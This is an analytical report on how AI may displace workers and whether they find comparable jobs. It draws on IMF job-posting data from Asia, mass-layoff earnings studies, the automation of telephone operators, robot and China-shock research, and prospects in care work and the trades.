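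The ILO warns that in developing economies disruption may arrive before productivity gains. Its research with the World Bank, which covers 135 countries, attributes this to gaps in digital access and differences in how people work. Gmyrek and colleagues find that developing economies have fewer jobs open to automation but comparable scope for AI to help workers. A bank clerk in a capital city already works at a connected computer, so the bank can automate the job as soon as the software is good enough. A rural nurse might benefit greatly from AI advice but have no reliable connection. A country could therefore lose the clerk's job without getting better nursing.

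Data on the use of AI show a similar divide. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF working paper, values the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. In developing economies, almost all of this value comes from a small group of professionals. In high-income countries it is spread more widely, and in many of them it is still spreading. Countries where English is not an official language have been slower to broaden their use of AI. The dollar figure does not measure workers' gains, because an employer can turn an hour saved into extra output, a shorter day or a smaller staff.

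Poorer countries may also get less of the spending that helped low-skill workers in parts of the United States. About one in twenty job postings in emerging markets lists a new skill, half the rate in advanced economies, so there are fewer newly well-paid people to eat in restaurants and hire cleaners. Because online postings overrepresent formal office jobs, Jaumotte and colleagues weighted them to match the work people actually do, which lowered South Africa's share by roughly 10 percentage points.

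Slow adoption may give poorer countries less time to prepare than people sometimes expect. Among new skills that spread from the United States, demand reached Denmark and the UK within two to four months, and Brazil and South Africa within eight or nine. Most workers in poorer countries may not encounter AI for years, but larger formal employers there seem to be less than a year behind the United States.

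### Office work for export

India and the Philippines have large industries that answer calls, process claims and write software for companies abroad. These jobs can disappear if those companies adopt AI, even if adoption in India itself is slow. National exposure figures understate the risk to these workers. India's overall figure is low because so many people farm, but almost everyone in an office that handles foreign insurance claims is exposed.

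Low pay gives workers some protection from being replaced by AI. Suppose an American insurer pays $40,000 a year for a claims clerk in Ohio and $10,000 for one in Manila. Software that does the same work for $20,000 replaces the clerk in Ohio but not the one in Manila. If the price falls to $8,000, it replaces both.

When the insurer replaces its clerk in Manila with software, the Philippines loses 10,000 dollars of export income, while the 8,000 dollars paid for the software and the 2,000 dollars saved stay abroad. If the insurer replaces its clerk in Ohio, it might cut premiums, and customers there could spend the difference at local businesses. Savings from automation may therefore create demand for other work in the world as a whole, but not in the country that lost the job.

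AI could also bring more work to these countries. If it helps a clerk in Manila handle the difficult claims that insurers now keep in Ohio, companies may move more work abroad. Whether these countries gain more jobs than they lose depends on whether AI needs human supervision. Insurers can employ clerks anywhere to check the software's decisions, but they won't need clerks in either country if it can settle claims alone.

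Evidence on this is still limited. Georgieva's October 2026 figure of a 10 percent fall in employers' demand for highly exposed occupations covers all of Asia and the Pacific, and it doesn't show how much of the fall was in work for foreign customers.

### Cheaper AI and informal work

In much of Latin America, a clerk who loses a formal job is more likely to turn to informal work, such as selling food or driving a taxi, than to wait for a similar job. More than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras are informal. Montes-Rojas and colleagues use a model to show when cheaper AI would push more people into informal work and when it would reduce their number.

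Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 percent fall in the price of AI, using a model that assumes only formal firms use AI and that they import it. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when prices change. If firms can easily substitute AI for staff, they need fewer formal workers, and more people work informally. If AI and staff work best together, cheaper AI makes formal workers more valuable, and formal employment, wages and investment all grow.

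People who were already informal can lose as well. In the model, the price of informal goods and services relative to formal ones is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{1-\omega}{\omega} \cdot \frac{C_f}{C_i}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

where $C_f$ and $C_i$ are the amounts of formal and informal goods that people consume, $\omega$ is the weight of formal goods in their spending, and $\eta$ measures how easily they switch between the two. Suppose displaced clerks raise the supply of street food and taxi rides by 10 percent, while consumption of formal goods stays the same. With $\eta = 1$, the relative price falls by about 9 percent. Customers spend the same total as before, but more sellers have to share it. With $\eta = 0.5$, the price falls by 17 percent and the total shrinks too. A street vendor whose own work has no exposure to AI would then bear part of the cost.

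This is a calibrated model, so it can't show which case applies. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite estimates that 2 to 5 percent of jobs in Latin America are at risk of automation, while AI could raise productivity in 8 to 14 percent. These estimates are mildly encouraging, but the jobs at risk are mostly formal, and formal employment also generates much of the tax revenue that could pay for support. If formal employment in a country of 100 workers falls from 50 to 47, the country has 6 percent fewer formal workers to tax and three more people without the protections of a formal job.

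## Did workers displaced in the past find comparable work?

Often they did not. Researchers who followed workers for years after mass layoffs found that those who were laid off earned much less, on average, than similar workers who kept their jobs. Some places eventually regained as many jobs as they had lost, but newcomers filled most of the new jobs.

### Measuring the cost of a layoff

Comparing someone's pay just before and after a layoff can badly understate the loss. Suppose a machinist earns 50,000 dollars a year until her factory gets into trouble and cuts overtime, which reduces her pay to 46,000 in her last year there. Five years after the layoff she earns 44,000 at a warehouse. She seems to have lost only 2,000 dollars a year, or about 4 percent. But machinists who also earned 50,000 and kept their jobs now earn 55,000, so her loss is closer to 11,000:

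$$\underbrace{(55{,}000 - 50{,}000)}_{\text{similar workers}} - \underbrace{(44{,}000 - 50{,}000)}_{\text{the machinist}} = 11{,}000$$

Researchers need several years of records from before a layoff to establish each worker's normal pay, and many years from after it to see whether the gap with workers who weren't laid off closes. They often study mass layoffs because a firm that dismisses one person may have chosen its weakest worker, while a plant closure puts good and bad workers out of work alike. The method can still overstate the loss if the comparison group includes only people who never lost a job in the years that followed, since they were luckier than average.

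In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) applied this approach to long-serving workers who left distressed firms in Pennsylvania in the early and mid-1980s. They used the state's administrative records to build earnings histories for a 5 percent sample of workers. The displaced workers' long-term losses averaged 25 percent a year, which would be $12,500 on a $50,000 salary. Like the machinist's, their losses began before they left. The losses varied little with age or sex, and more with the workers' former industry and the state of the local labour market.

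Displaced workers lost less in Connecticut than in Pennsylvania. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* estimates Connecticut losses at more than 30 percent initially and up to 15 percent six years later. In both states, the losses fell mainly on people who received unemployment insurance, and an unusually high proportion of Pennsylvania's displaced workers received it. When the average loss is 15 percent, some workers may therefore have moved straight into similar jobs while others lost far more.

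Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate the earnings men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting future losses at 5 percent a year. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years.

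At that discount rate, a dollar a year for 20 years is worth about $12.50 today. A loss of 1.4 years' earnings is therefore equivalent to an 11 percent pay cut lasting 20 years, and a loss of 2.8 years' earnings to a 22 percent cut.

US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, so the lower figure is the better guide to a layoff now. But if Gopinath is right that firms will wait for a recession before they replace many workers with AI, the layoffs will come when they cost workers about twice as much. (Part of the difference may arise because recessions hit different industries and people.)

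These losses are for men under 50 who had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the vulnerable clerical workers Manning and Aguirre identified are women. Losses in Pennsylvania varied little by sex, so women who have held their jobs for years might well lose similar amounts. People who have just started a job probably lose less, because they have built up less pay and experience there. These studies don't cover young people who never get a first job.

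On average, then, long-serving workers who lost their jobs did not find comparable work. Total US employment grew over the 1980s and 1990s even while many of these workers were still earning less, which is consistent with the claim that the economy keeps enough jobs.

### Why the new job pays less

Mass layoffs happen for many reasons, including lost customers and bad management, so these losses do not measure the harm from technology alone. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) tried to estimate technology's share. They measured how much each occupation had changed using the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online vacancies, and concluded that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

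The 45 percent is the share of laid-off workers' earnings losses that is due to technological change, not the share of layoffs it caused. Suppose an insurer loses a big contract and dismisses a clerk, who ends up earning 20 percent less. On average, about 9 of those 20 points would be due to technological change, even though no machine took the clerk's job. New clerk jobs require skills that the clerk doesn't have, so the clerk moves to an occupation where the old skills are still useful but the pay is lower. Braxton and Taska explain in the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* that people who left the occupations that changed most account for the result.

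AI could therefore make layoffs more expensive for workers even when it doesn't cause them. Neither counts of job cuts that employers blame on AI nor data on total employment would include this cost.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) combined Dutch workers' records with their firms' spending on automation from 2000 to 2016, across all private industries except finance. Firms tend to spend little on automation in most years and a lot in one, so they could compare workers' earnings before and after a large purchase with the earnings of workers whose firms were not automating at the time.

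Bessen and colleagues found that after a firm automated, its workers became more likely to leave. Over five years, the firm's workers lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or 3,600 euros on a salary of 40,000. This was mainly because they worked fewer days, so time without a job seems to have mattered more than lower daily pay, at least in those five years. An earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction* (2019), put the loss at 11 percent and found that benefits offset only part of it.

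The Dutch loss is much smaller than the American ones, but it is an average that includes people who kept their jobs at the automating firm. If one worker in ten left because of the new machines and the other nine lost nothing, each leaver would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay. Older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms lost more than others.

*Firm-Level Automation* (2020), a companion paper, reports that employment and revenue grew faster at firms that automated than at firms that didn't, although job growth at the automating firms slowed markedly around the time they invested. A business can therefore add jobs over the years while some of its former staff are still worse off.

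Bessen and colleagues found no similar losses when firms invested in computers. This is a mildly hopeful precedent for AI that office workers use as a tool, but it is less relevant to AI agents that settle claims on their own, which are closer to what the researchers counted as automation.

### What happened to the telephone operators

Few machines have taken over a common job as suddenly as the automatic telephone exchange. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how it affected existing operators and the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

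In 1920, about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, as were about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work was demanding, but former operators described it as better paid and more interesting than factory work. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. It did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so the study is mainly about white women.

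Many women worked as telephone operators only briefly. Turnover reached 40 percent a year, so an exchange with 100 operators might employ about 400 women over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. Eliminating a job like this closes a route into work for many more people than hold the job at any one time.

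AT&T automated because the network was becoming too complicated to run by hand. $N$ subscribers have $N(N-1)/2$ possible connections, or 4,950 for 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for 10,000. Dial telephones let customers make local calls without an operator. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. The number of young operators in a city then fell by 50 to 80 percent.

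Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers to dial service from AT&T's archives and old newspapers. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that got dial service by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to automate first. But the timing was also partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not change over until 1939.

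Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that automated were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be telephone operators than those in other cities. The gap was no larger because most operators in both groups of cities had left the occupation by then. Women in the cities that automated were only about 1 percentage point more likely to have moved to another job in the telephone industry. Those who had been over 25, and were more likely to have made the job a career, were also about 7 percentage points less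 likely to be working at all than their counterparts in other cities.

Automation made women who still worked about 10 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would have had without automation. The census recorded no incomes before 1940, so this figure is based on typical pay in each occupation and does not capture pay cuts for women who stayed in the same kind of work.

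For a 1933 US government report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, investigators surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and other businesses. The other 27, about a third, had no reported job. Many of the operators had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. They took other jobs instead, and their employment rate hardly changed. The share who were married or in school hardly changed either.

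| Change after automation, among working women | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 points (uncertain) | +0.55 points |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typical pay of their occupations | 1.9% lower | no clear change |

Women in their early twenties found roughly comparable work, while the youngest more often ended up in restaurant jobs that paid less.

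The finding that overall employment held up is less certain than it sounds. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, but the employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.84 percentage points either way. The estimate alone is therefore consistent with no other jobs having replaced them. The growth in typing and restaurant work is better evidence that other jobs did replace them.

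It isn't obvious why employers wanted the extra typists and waitresses. Cheaper calls can't explain it, because telephone rates usually rose after a changeover to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women were taking these jobs from other groups. They also found no clear fall in wages, though their data can't rule out a 10 percent change.

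They think employers found new uses for workers who had suddenly become easier to hire, which is a form of the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The job title "medical stenographer", for example, dates from this period.

In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after telephone exchanges were automated. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing also created fewer new jobs for them. Operators made up only 2 percent of women in the workforce, and displaced workers may have more trouble finding other work if AI displaces a much larger share of workers at the same time.

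This case is mostly consistent with the claims about total jobs and places, but it contradicts the claim about the displaced workers themselves. American payroll data since 2022 show a different pattern so far. Older workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, while young people have missed out on jobs in those occupations. The operators' successors are an encouraging precedent for those young people, provided that other employers want to hire them.

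### Robots and local employment

Researchers usually test whether places recover by comparing areas instead of following individuals. *Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, compares US commuting zones with more and less exposure to industrial robots. Brown reports for MIT Sloan that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42 percent and the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points, which adds up to about 400,000 lost jobs.

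If six in ten adults work, there are roughly 1,670 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2 percent of those adults is 3.3 people. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives the same figure for workers replaced per robot nationally. The loss is larger in the area where the robot arrives, at 5.6 workers per robot, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), which summarises an earlier version of the research. The national loss is smaller because buyers all over the country benefit if robots make cars cheaper.

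As in Huang's study of AI, the areas most exposed to robots had not been following different trends beforehand. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the effect of robots was separate from those of imports, offshoring and other computer equipment. But they caution that the net effect on the labour market is difficult to measure, and their 2017 estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

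This is evidence against the claim that places recover what they lost, at least within the years the study covers. It counts only slightly against the claim about total jobs, because 400,000 is about a quarter of 1 percent of US employment, and growth elsewhere can easily offset a loss of that size. It can't test the claim about individuals, because the employed share of an area's population falls by the same amount whether laid-off welders never work again or find new jobs that school leavers would otherwise have taken.

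### Factory towns and Chinese imports

Imports can displace workers much as machines do, by giving customers a cheaper way to get what the workers made. US imports from China grew rapidly in the 2000s, and economists have studied their effects on local employment extensively. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared commuting zones whose industries faced more of this competition with those whose industries faced less.

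Competition from China levelled off in 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the more exposed areas still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. Over the whole period, Chinese competition reduced the share of the population in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the actual fall. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, 86 percent of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate, and other kinds of work made up for the rest.

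Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* describes migration out of the affected areas as modest, and mostly by foreign-born workers and native-born adults aged 25 to 39. Economists had expected more people to leave, which would have spread the harm across the country. The harm was concentrated in areas with fewer graduates than average. It grew until 2013 and persisted until at least 2018.

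On this evidence, affected areas did not recover for at least two decades after imports began to surge. But a fall in an area's employment rate doesn't show which residents are out of work, or whether the people who lost their jobs got the new ones.

### Who took the new jobs?

In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues linked employers' records to census data to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They could see where workers in exposed areas went and where the people in new local jobs had come from.

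The number of jobs in exposed areas recovered after 2010. Factories kept cutting jobs, but other employers added more. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* reports that overall employment had grown by 2 percentage points by 2019. But the share of residents with jobs stayed low because the population had also grown.

The number of people with jobs can rise even as the share of adults in work falls. Suppose 70,000 of a town's 100,000 working-age adults have jobs. Factories then cut 4,000 jobs while hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants add 5,000, and the working-age population grows to 104,000. Employment rises to 71,000, but the share of working-age adults with jobs falls from 70 to 68 percent.

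Former factory workers took very few of the new jobs. Almost all the recovery came from young adults and from immigrants starting their first job in the United States. Many of the young adults had been too young to work when imports surged. Hispanic workers, women and graduates gained disproportionately. Most of the growth was in relatively low-paying industries, such as retail, hospitality and some health care.

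People who had worked in manufacturing when the competition arrived were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or move into lower-paid jobs in other industries. These outcomes were most common among low earners and people without a degree. On average, the former factory workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. Most stayed in the labour force, and they became less likely to take a job in another area. Autor and colleagues describe them as ageing in place while the community around them changed.

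In this study, the exposed areas regained the number of jobs they had lost, but not their former employment rate or factory wages. The evidence that the same people found comparable work is even weaker, because most of the adjustment came from a new generation of workers, as it had in the cities that lost their telephone operators. This adjustment was slow relative to a career. A factory worker who was 45 in 2000 was already 55 when local employment began to recover.

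### Cheaper goods, national gains and doubts about the estimates

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of what people saved on cheaper goods. Their finding takes into account the main objection to these studies, which is that they leave out what everyone gained, such as cheaper furniture in a town that lost a furniture factory. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* puts the share of Americans with net losses at 6.3 percent.

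If only 6.3 percent of Americans lost overall, trade with China may have been good for most people, which supports the reply. But that is still about 20 million people. The estimate also appears to be based on average incomes in each area, so it would not count a displaced worker who lost heavily in an area that gained on average.

Comparing areas also can't measure gains that reach all of them equally, as with AI and cities. Some countries did gain jobs from trade with China. According to research that Autor and colleagues review, places in Japan whose industries imported more from China gained jobs, because their firms could buy cheaper parts and export more. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain, which bought much more from China without selling much more to it. Whether a country gains or loses jobs overall therefore depends on what it sells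 as well as what it buys. Countries that make AI hardware could similarly gain from AI while it displaces office workers elsewhere.

The estimates are also open to doubt. Any national total depends on how easily people can move or stop working in the researchers' model. American workers have moved more readily in other cases, such as the rise and fall of coal mining, so the low migration after Chinese competition may not be typical. New data can also change the overall picture. The 2021 study emphasised lasting damage to employment rates, but four years later three of the same economists, with two others, reported that the number of jobs had more than recovered. The two results are compatible, but someone who had read only the first would probably have expected those towns to have fewer jobs.

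These objections matter most for claims about places and the nation. They do much less to support the claim about individuals, because cheaper goods help both the machinist and her former colleagues, which hardly narrows the gap between them. If imports or robots cut her cost of living by 2 percent, she gains the equivalent of about $900 a year, but the layoff still costs her $11,000.

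## Are workers exposed to AI moving into other jobs?

Few workers exposed to AI seem to be moving into other jobs so far. IMF economists found that employers in Asia have advertised fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found no shift of workers into less exposed ones. Most of the evidence comes from job postings, which count openings and can't show what happened to people who lost their jobs.

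### Forty million job postings

The IMF published this research on 15 October 2026 as "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era", the second chapter of its regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific. Lee (2026) describes it in detail in Korean in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*. The economists collected about 40 million online postings from 19 economies, from low-income to advanced, with monthly data up to April 2026. They sorted occupations by the exposure scores of Pizzinelli and colleagues, then compared postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month. For example, a hiring freeze at Indonesian banks in March would reduce postings for both clerks and security guards, so it wouldn't change the gap between them. The economists also adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home.

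Demand for occupations more and less exposed to AI moved almost together before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Little changed at first, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ชี้ AI ทำให้ความต้องการจ้างงานลด 10%* (2026), which reported a talk by Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific department. In 2024 and 2025, demand for the more exposed occupations fell behind, and the gap reached almost 10 percent. Kirti cited programming as an example of more exposed work and managing relationships with business partners and suppliers as an example of less exposed work (林, 2026, *IMF談亞洲徵才*).

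The 10 percent fall in postings for exposed jobs is relative to postings for less exposed jobs, which Georgieva didn't make clear when she cited the figure in her October blog post. If both started at 100 and postings for less exposed jobs rose to 110, those for exposed jobs would now stand at 99. If postings for less exposed jobs instead fell to 80, those for exposed jobs would stand at 72. The figure measures vacancies, so it doesn't mean that employers dismissed a tenth of their programmers.

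Online postings also miss a lot of Asian work, since they overrepresent formal employers and, according to an Asian Development Bank paper that 林 cites, urban and digitally advanced ones. Lee points out that the effect looks small in low-income countries, but this could be because AI has not spread there or because most hiring happens offline. An average for 19 economies may not fit many of them. Economists at the World Bank and AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, studied 555 million postings from 84 countries. AMRO's *The Uneven Impacts of Generative AI on Labor Demand Across Countries* (2026) concludes that generative AI affects demand for workers differently across countries.

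### Why did the fall stop?

Kirti compared the postings with the length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they would take a person. When ChatGPT came out, AI could do tasks that take a few seconds, such as simple arithmetic. Postings for exposed jobs fell behind at about the time AI could handle hour-long tasks, such as finding and fixing an error in a program. AI has since progressed to tasks that take a full day, such as building a model of what drives a company's sales, but the gap in postings has not widened. "Employers do still want people in these jobs," Kirti told the news agency Xinhua (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*).

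The IMF economists attribute this partly to new demand for skills such as writing instructions for AI systems and building AI agents, which appear increasingly often in postings for exposed occupations. According to bangkokbiznews, demand for AI skills is twice as high in the most exposed occupations as in others. About 6 percent of firms ask for AI skills in their postings, and these firms have increased their hiring faster than the rest, even in exposed occupations. According to webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026), this suggests that AI can complement people while reducing demand for some tasks.

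The comparison between firms is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, growth may have led to adoption and not the reverse. The 6 percent is a minimum, because a firm can use AI without mentioning it in a job advertisement. The almost 10 percent fall in postings already includes those of firms that use AI, so their faster hiring does not offset it any further. According to Lee, the economists concluded that the loss of demand had so far outweighed the new opportunities.

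The pause may also be short. The postings data end in April 2026, and employers took more than a year to react to ChatGPT, so they may need as long to react to AI that can do a day's work. Lee adds that high interest rates and slow growth overlapped with the fall in 2024 and 2025. If they caused part of the fall, their easing could have helped end it, and the pause would be weaker evidence about AI.

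Findings from the United States are a reason for caution about attributing the gap in Asia to AI. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also compared postings for more and less exposed occupations since late 2022. It found that hiring had slowed overall, with little sign of a separate fall due to AI. If AI explains most of the gap in Asia, one would expect a gap at least as large in the United States, where many of the new skills appear first. However, the studies use different exposure measures, and the payroll records suggest that American losses are concentrated among beginners, which postings for all levels of experience could easily hide.

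### Flat hiring can still shrink an occupation

When postings stop falling, it is tempting to conclude that the damage has stopped too. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers. Each year a tenth of them leave and employers hire 100 replacements. Then employers cut hiring by 10 percent, to 90 a year, and keep it there. After $t$ years the number of workers is

$$E_t = 900 + 100 \times 0.9^{t}$$

The occupation has 990 workers after one year, 959 after five and 935 after ten. Although hiring has been flat, employment is still shrinking towards 900. Another ten applicants miss out each year, for a total of fifty after five years. For a recovery, employers would have to return to 100 hires a year, and exceed that for a while to make room for those who missed out earlier.

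Real occupations may shrink more slowly than this because people tend to keep their jobs when openings are scarce. Lee reports that the IMF economists also expect the effect to build gradually, since postings reflect only new hiring.

The same arithmetic helps reconcile the Asian results with the American payroll records. Among young Americans, the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations kept widening in the year to June 2026, while the gap in Asian job postings was steady. The data cover different countries and age groups, but both results could reflect the same pattern, because a constant shortfall in hiring produces a growing shortfall in employment for years.

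### Staying put

About 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, according to Lee, and the IMF economists found no overall shift from more exposed to less exposed work. Lee considers this the most important result in the chapter. He thinks that when jobs change faster than people can move, affected workers are left where they are, even if demand has stopped falling.

That may be right, but there is a less gloomy explanation. If employers adjust by hiring less, people already in exposed jobs keep them and have no particular reason to leave. Few workers would then move because few are displaced, whatever their prospects elsewhere. The lack of movement is therefore weak evidence about whether other occupations can absorb displaced workers.

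A modest shift toward less exposed jobs would also be hard to detect without a very large survey. About 50 in every 1,000 exposed workers change occupation each year. If 20 of them normally move to less exposed work, and AI raises that number by a fifth, only four more workers in every 1,000 would make that move each year.

Workers can also adapt without changing occupation. According to IMF research cited in a text on AI and jobs republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group in New York, jobs evolve through changes in the skills an occupation requires as well as through moves between occupations. Statistics on occupational moves would miss an insurance clerk who learns to supervise the claims software, though the clerk's work and pay may be quite different.

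### The usual ways out of an exposed job

Before generative AI, people regularly left jobs exposed to AI, often for better ones. In the IMF working paper *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) traced these moves in Britain and Brazil, sorting occupations by exposure and complementarity, as the IMF does for its 40 percent figure.

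In both countries, graduates often moved from jobs with high exposure and low complementarity to jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, as when a legal assistant qualifies as a lawyer. Young graduates made this kind of move most often, and average pay rose with it. Brazilians without a degree were much more likely to leave relatively well-paid exposed jobs for low-exposure work, which usually paid less.

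The route that seems to offer graduates a way out begins in the jobs that AI is most likely to take over, which Cazzaniga and colleagues call stepping-stone jobs. If law firms stop hiring assistants, some people who would have become lawyers will never start at a law firm, even if no current assistant loses a job.

The pay increases are also a poor guide to what displaced workers can expect. People who leave voluntarily usually have a better offer already, while those who are laid off have to take what is available before their savings run out. This is one reason the studies of mass layoffs found large and lasting losses. The mobility figures are more useful for showing which moves are realistic. A young graduate often moves to a better office job, while a Brazilian clerk without a degree is more likely to leave office work.

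### Young economies and ageing ones

According to bangkokbiznews, developing countries in Asia need to create about 150 million jobs over the next ten years for their growing young populations. That is about 15 million a year, not counting jobs for workers displaced by AI.

Suppose an ageing country and a young country each have 100 workers and 100 jobs. Ten years later, 90 people want work in the ageing country, where many have retired, and 120 want work in the young one. If AI eliminates five jobs in each country, the ageing country still has 95 jobs for 90 people, while the young country needs 25 new jobs instead of 20 to employ everyone.

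The kind of job also matters. Hennig and Khan estimate that about half of all jobs in Asia's advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with only about a quarter in its emerging ones. But Lee reports the IMF's warning that in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, jobs yet to be created are more exposed than the ones people hold today. Rice farming is fairly safe from AI, but university graduates entering the workforce in Manila or Jakarta want jobs such as accounting, which are much less safe.

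Factories used to employ many of the people who left farming. *IMF's Krishna Srinivasan on Asia Pacific economic outlook* (Neo, 2026), an interview with the IMF's Asia director, describes how factories now rely more on technology and how fragmented trade makes it even harder to create jobs. That leaves services, where the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* finds that young, moderately educated workers are vulnerable, especially in business services and information technology.

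Some of these economies were already struggling to provide suitable jobs. According to the chapter's figures, cited by Lee, graduate unemployment is close to 30 percent in some emerging economies, and about 70 percent of graduates in the Philippines do work that doesn't require a degree. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of either. A Filipino graduate working in a shop counts toward total employment just as she would if she were an engineer. If AI reduces office hiring, more people could end up in such jobs without total employment falling.

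The IMF is more hopeful about ageing economies, where it expects AI to help offset the shrinking workforce if its use spreads evenly instead of deepening existing disparities, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

South Korea is a good test because its population is ageing quickly. Lee cites a Bank of Korea analysis which found that people aged 15 to 29 lost 211,000 jobs in the three years to July 2025, while people in their fifties gained 209,000. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 98.6 percent of the young people's losses. Employment for the two groups together fell by about 2,000, which would hardly show in national statistics.

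Korean experts disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The number of young Koreans is falling, so they would hold fewer jobs even without AI, but population decline alone doesn't explain why almost all of the decline in their employment occurred in exposed industries. Whatever the cause, a general labour shortage did not guarantee young people entry-level jobs. Employers who are short of staff can keep experienced workers longer and use AI for the work that beginners used to do.

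### Care work and the trades

In the United States, care work has the most openings for displaced clerical workers, but it pays less. Secretaries and administrative assistants earned a median of about $47,000 a year in May 2024, while home health and personal care aides earned about $35,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau projected around 766,000 openings a year for aides between 2024 and 2034, and most of these jobs require only a high-school diploma and short training.

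A secretary could probably become an aide within weeks but would earn about a quarter less, a pay cut of $12,000 a year. This would count as absorption if that means the economy keeps enough jobs, but not if it means the same people find comparable work. The large number of openings is less encouraging than it seems because only about a tenth come from growth in the occupation, and the rest arise because other people leave it.

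Skilled trades pay more. Electricians earned about $62,000, a third more than secretaries, and AI can do little of the physical work. But most electricians train for four or five years as apprentices, and the bureau projected only about 81,000 openings a year. Manning and Aguirre count 1.7 million secretaries, not including legal, medical and executive ones. Even if every electrician opening went to one of these secretaries, placing them all would take 21 years. The trades are a realistic option for some young people choosing a first career, but much less realistic for a 56-year-old secretary who would finish training at 60.

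These two occupations suggest a problem with expecting displaced workers to move into the jobs where AI is least useful. Jobs that are easy to enter tend to pay badly, partly for that reason, and a large inflow of former clerks would hold their pay down further. Well-paid jobs usually have entry barriers that protect the people already in them from this competition.

### New work with AI

Jobs that require AI skills would suit many office workers better, and demand for those skills is growing from a low base. World Bank researchers found that the share of job postings in South Asia that were AI-related rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent between January 2023 and March 2025.

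Georgieva reported in January 2026 that British and American job postings listing a new skill pay about 3 percent more. Those listing four or more can pay up to 15 percent more in Britain and 8.5 percent more in the United States. These figures cover all new skills, not only those related to AI. They also compare different jobs, and a posting with four new skills may pay well because the job is demanding, so a clerk who took courses in all four could not count on a 15 percent raise.

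Kirti divides the AI skills that Asian employers want into three kinds: a general ability to use AI in everyday work, specialist knowledge such as how to build agents, and the ability to connect AI with a company's existing data and knowledge. A claims clerk who has handled disputed claims for fifteen years could have an advantage in the third, because they know which files are unreliable and which exceptions the manual leaves out. But much of that knowledge is specific to the clerk's current employer, so it would be worth less after a layoff.

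In Asia and the Pacific, job postings in occupations that traditionally need few digital skills have become slightly more likely to require some. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share requiring none fell by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the change was towards basic skills, which former office workers already have, so it may help displaced clerks a little and disadvantage people who have never used a computer at work.

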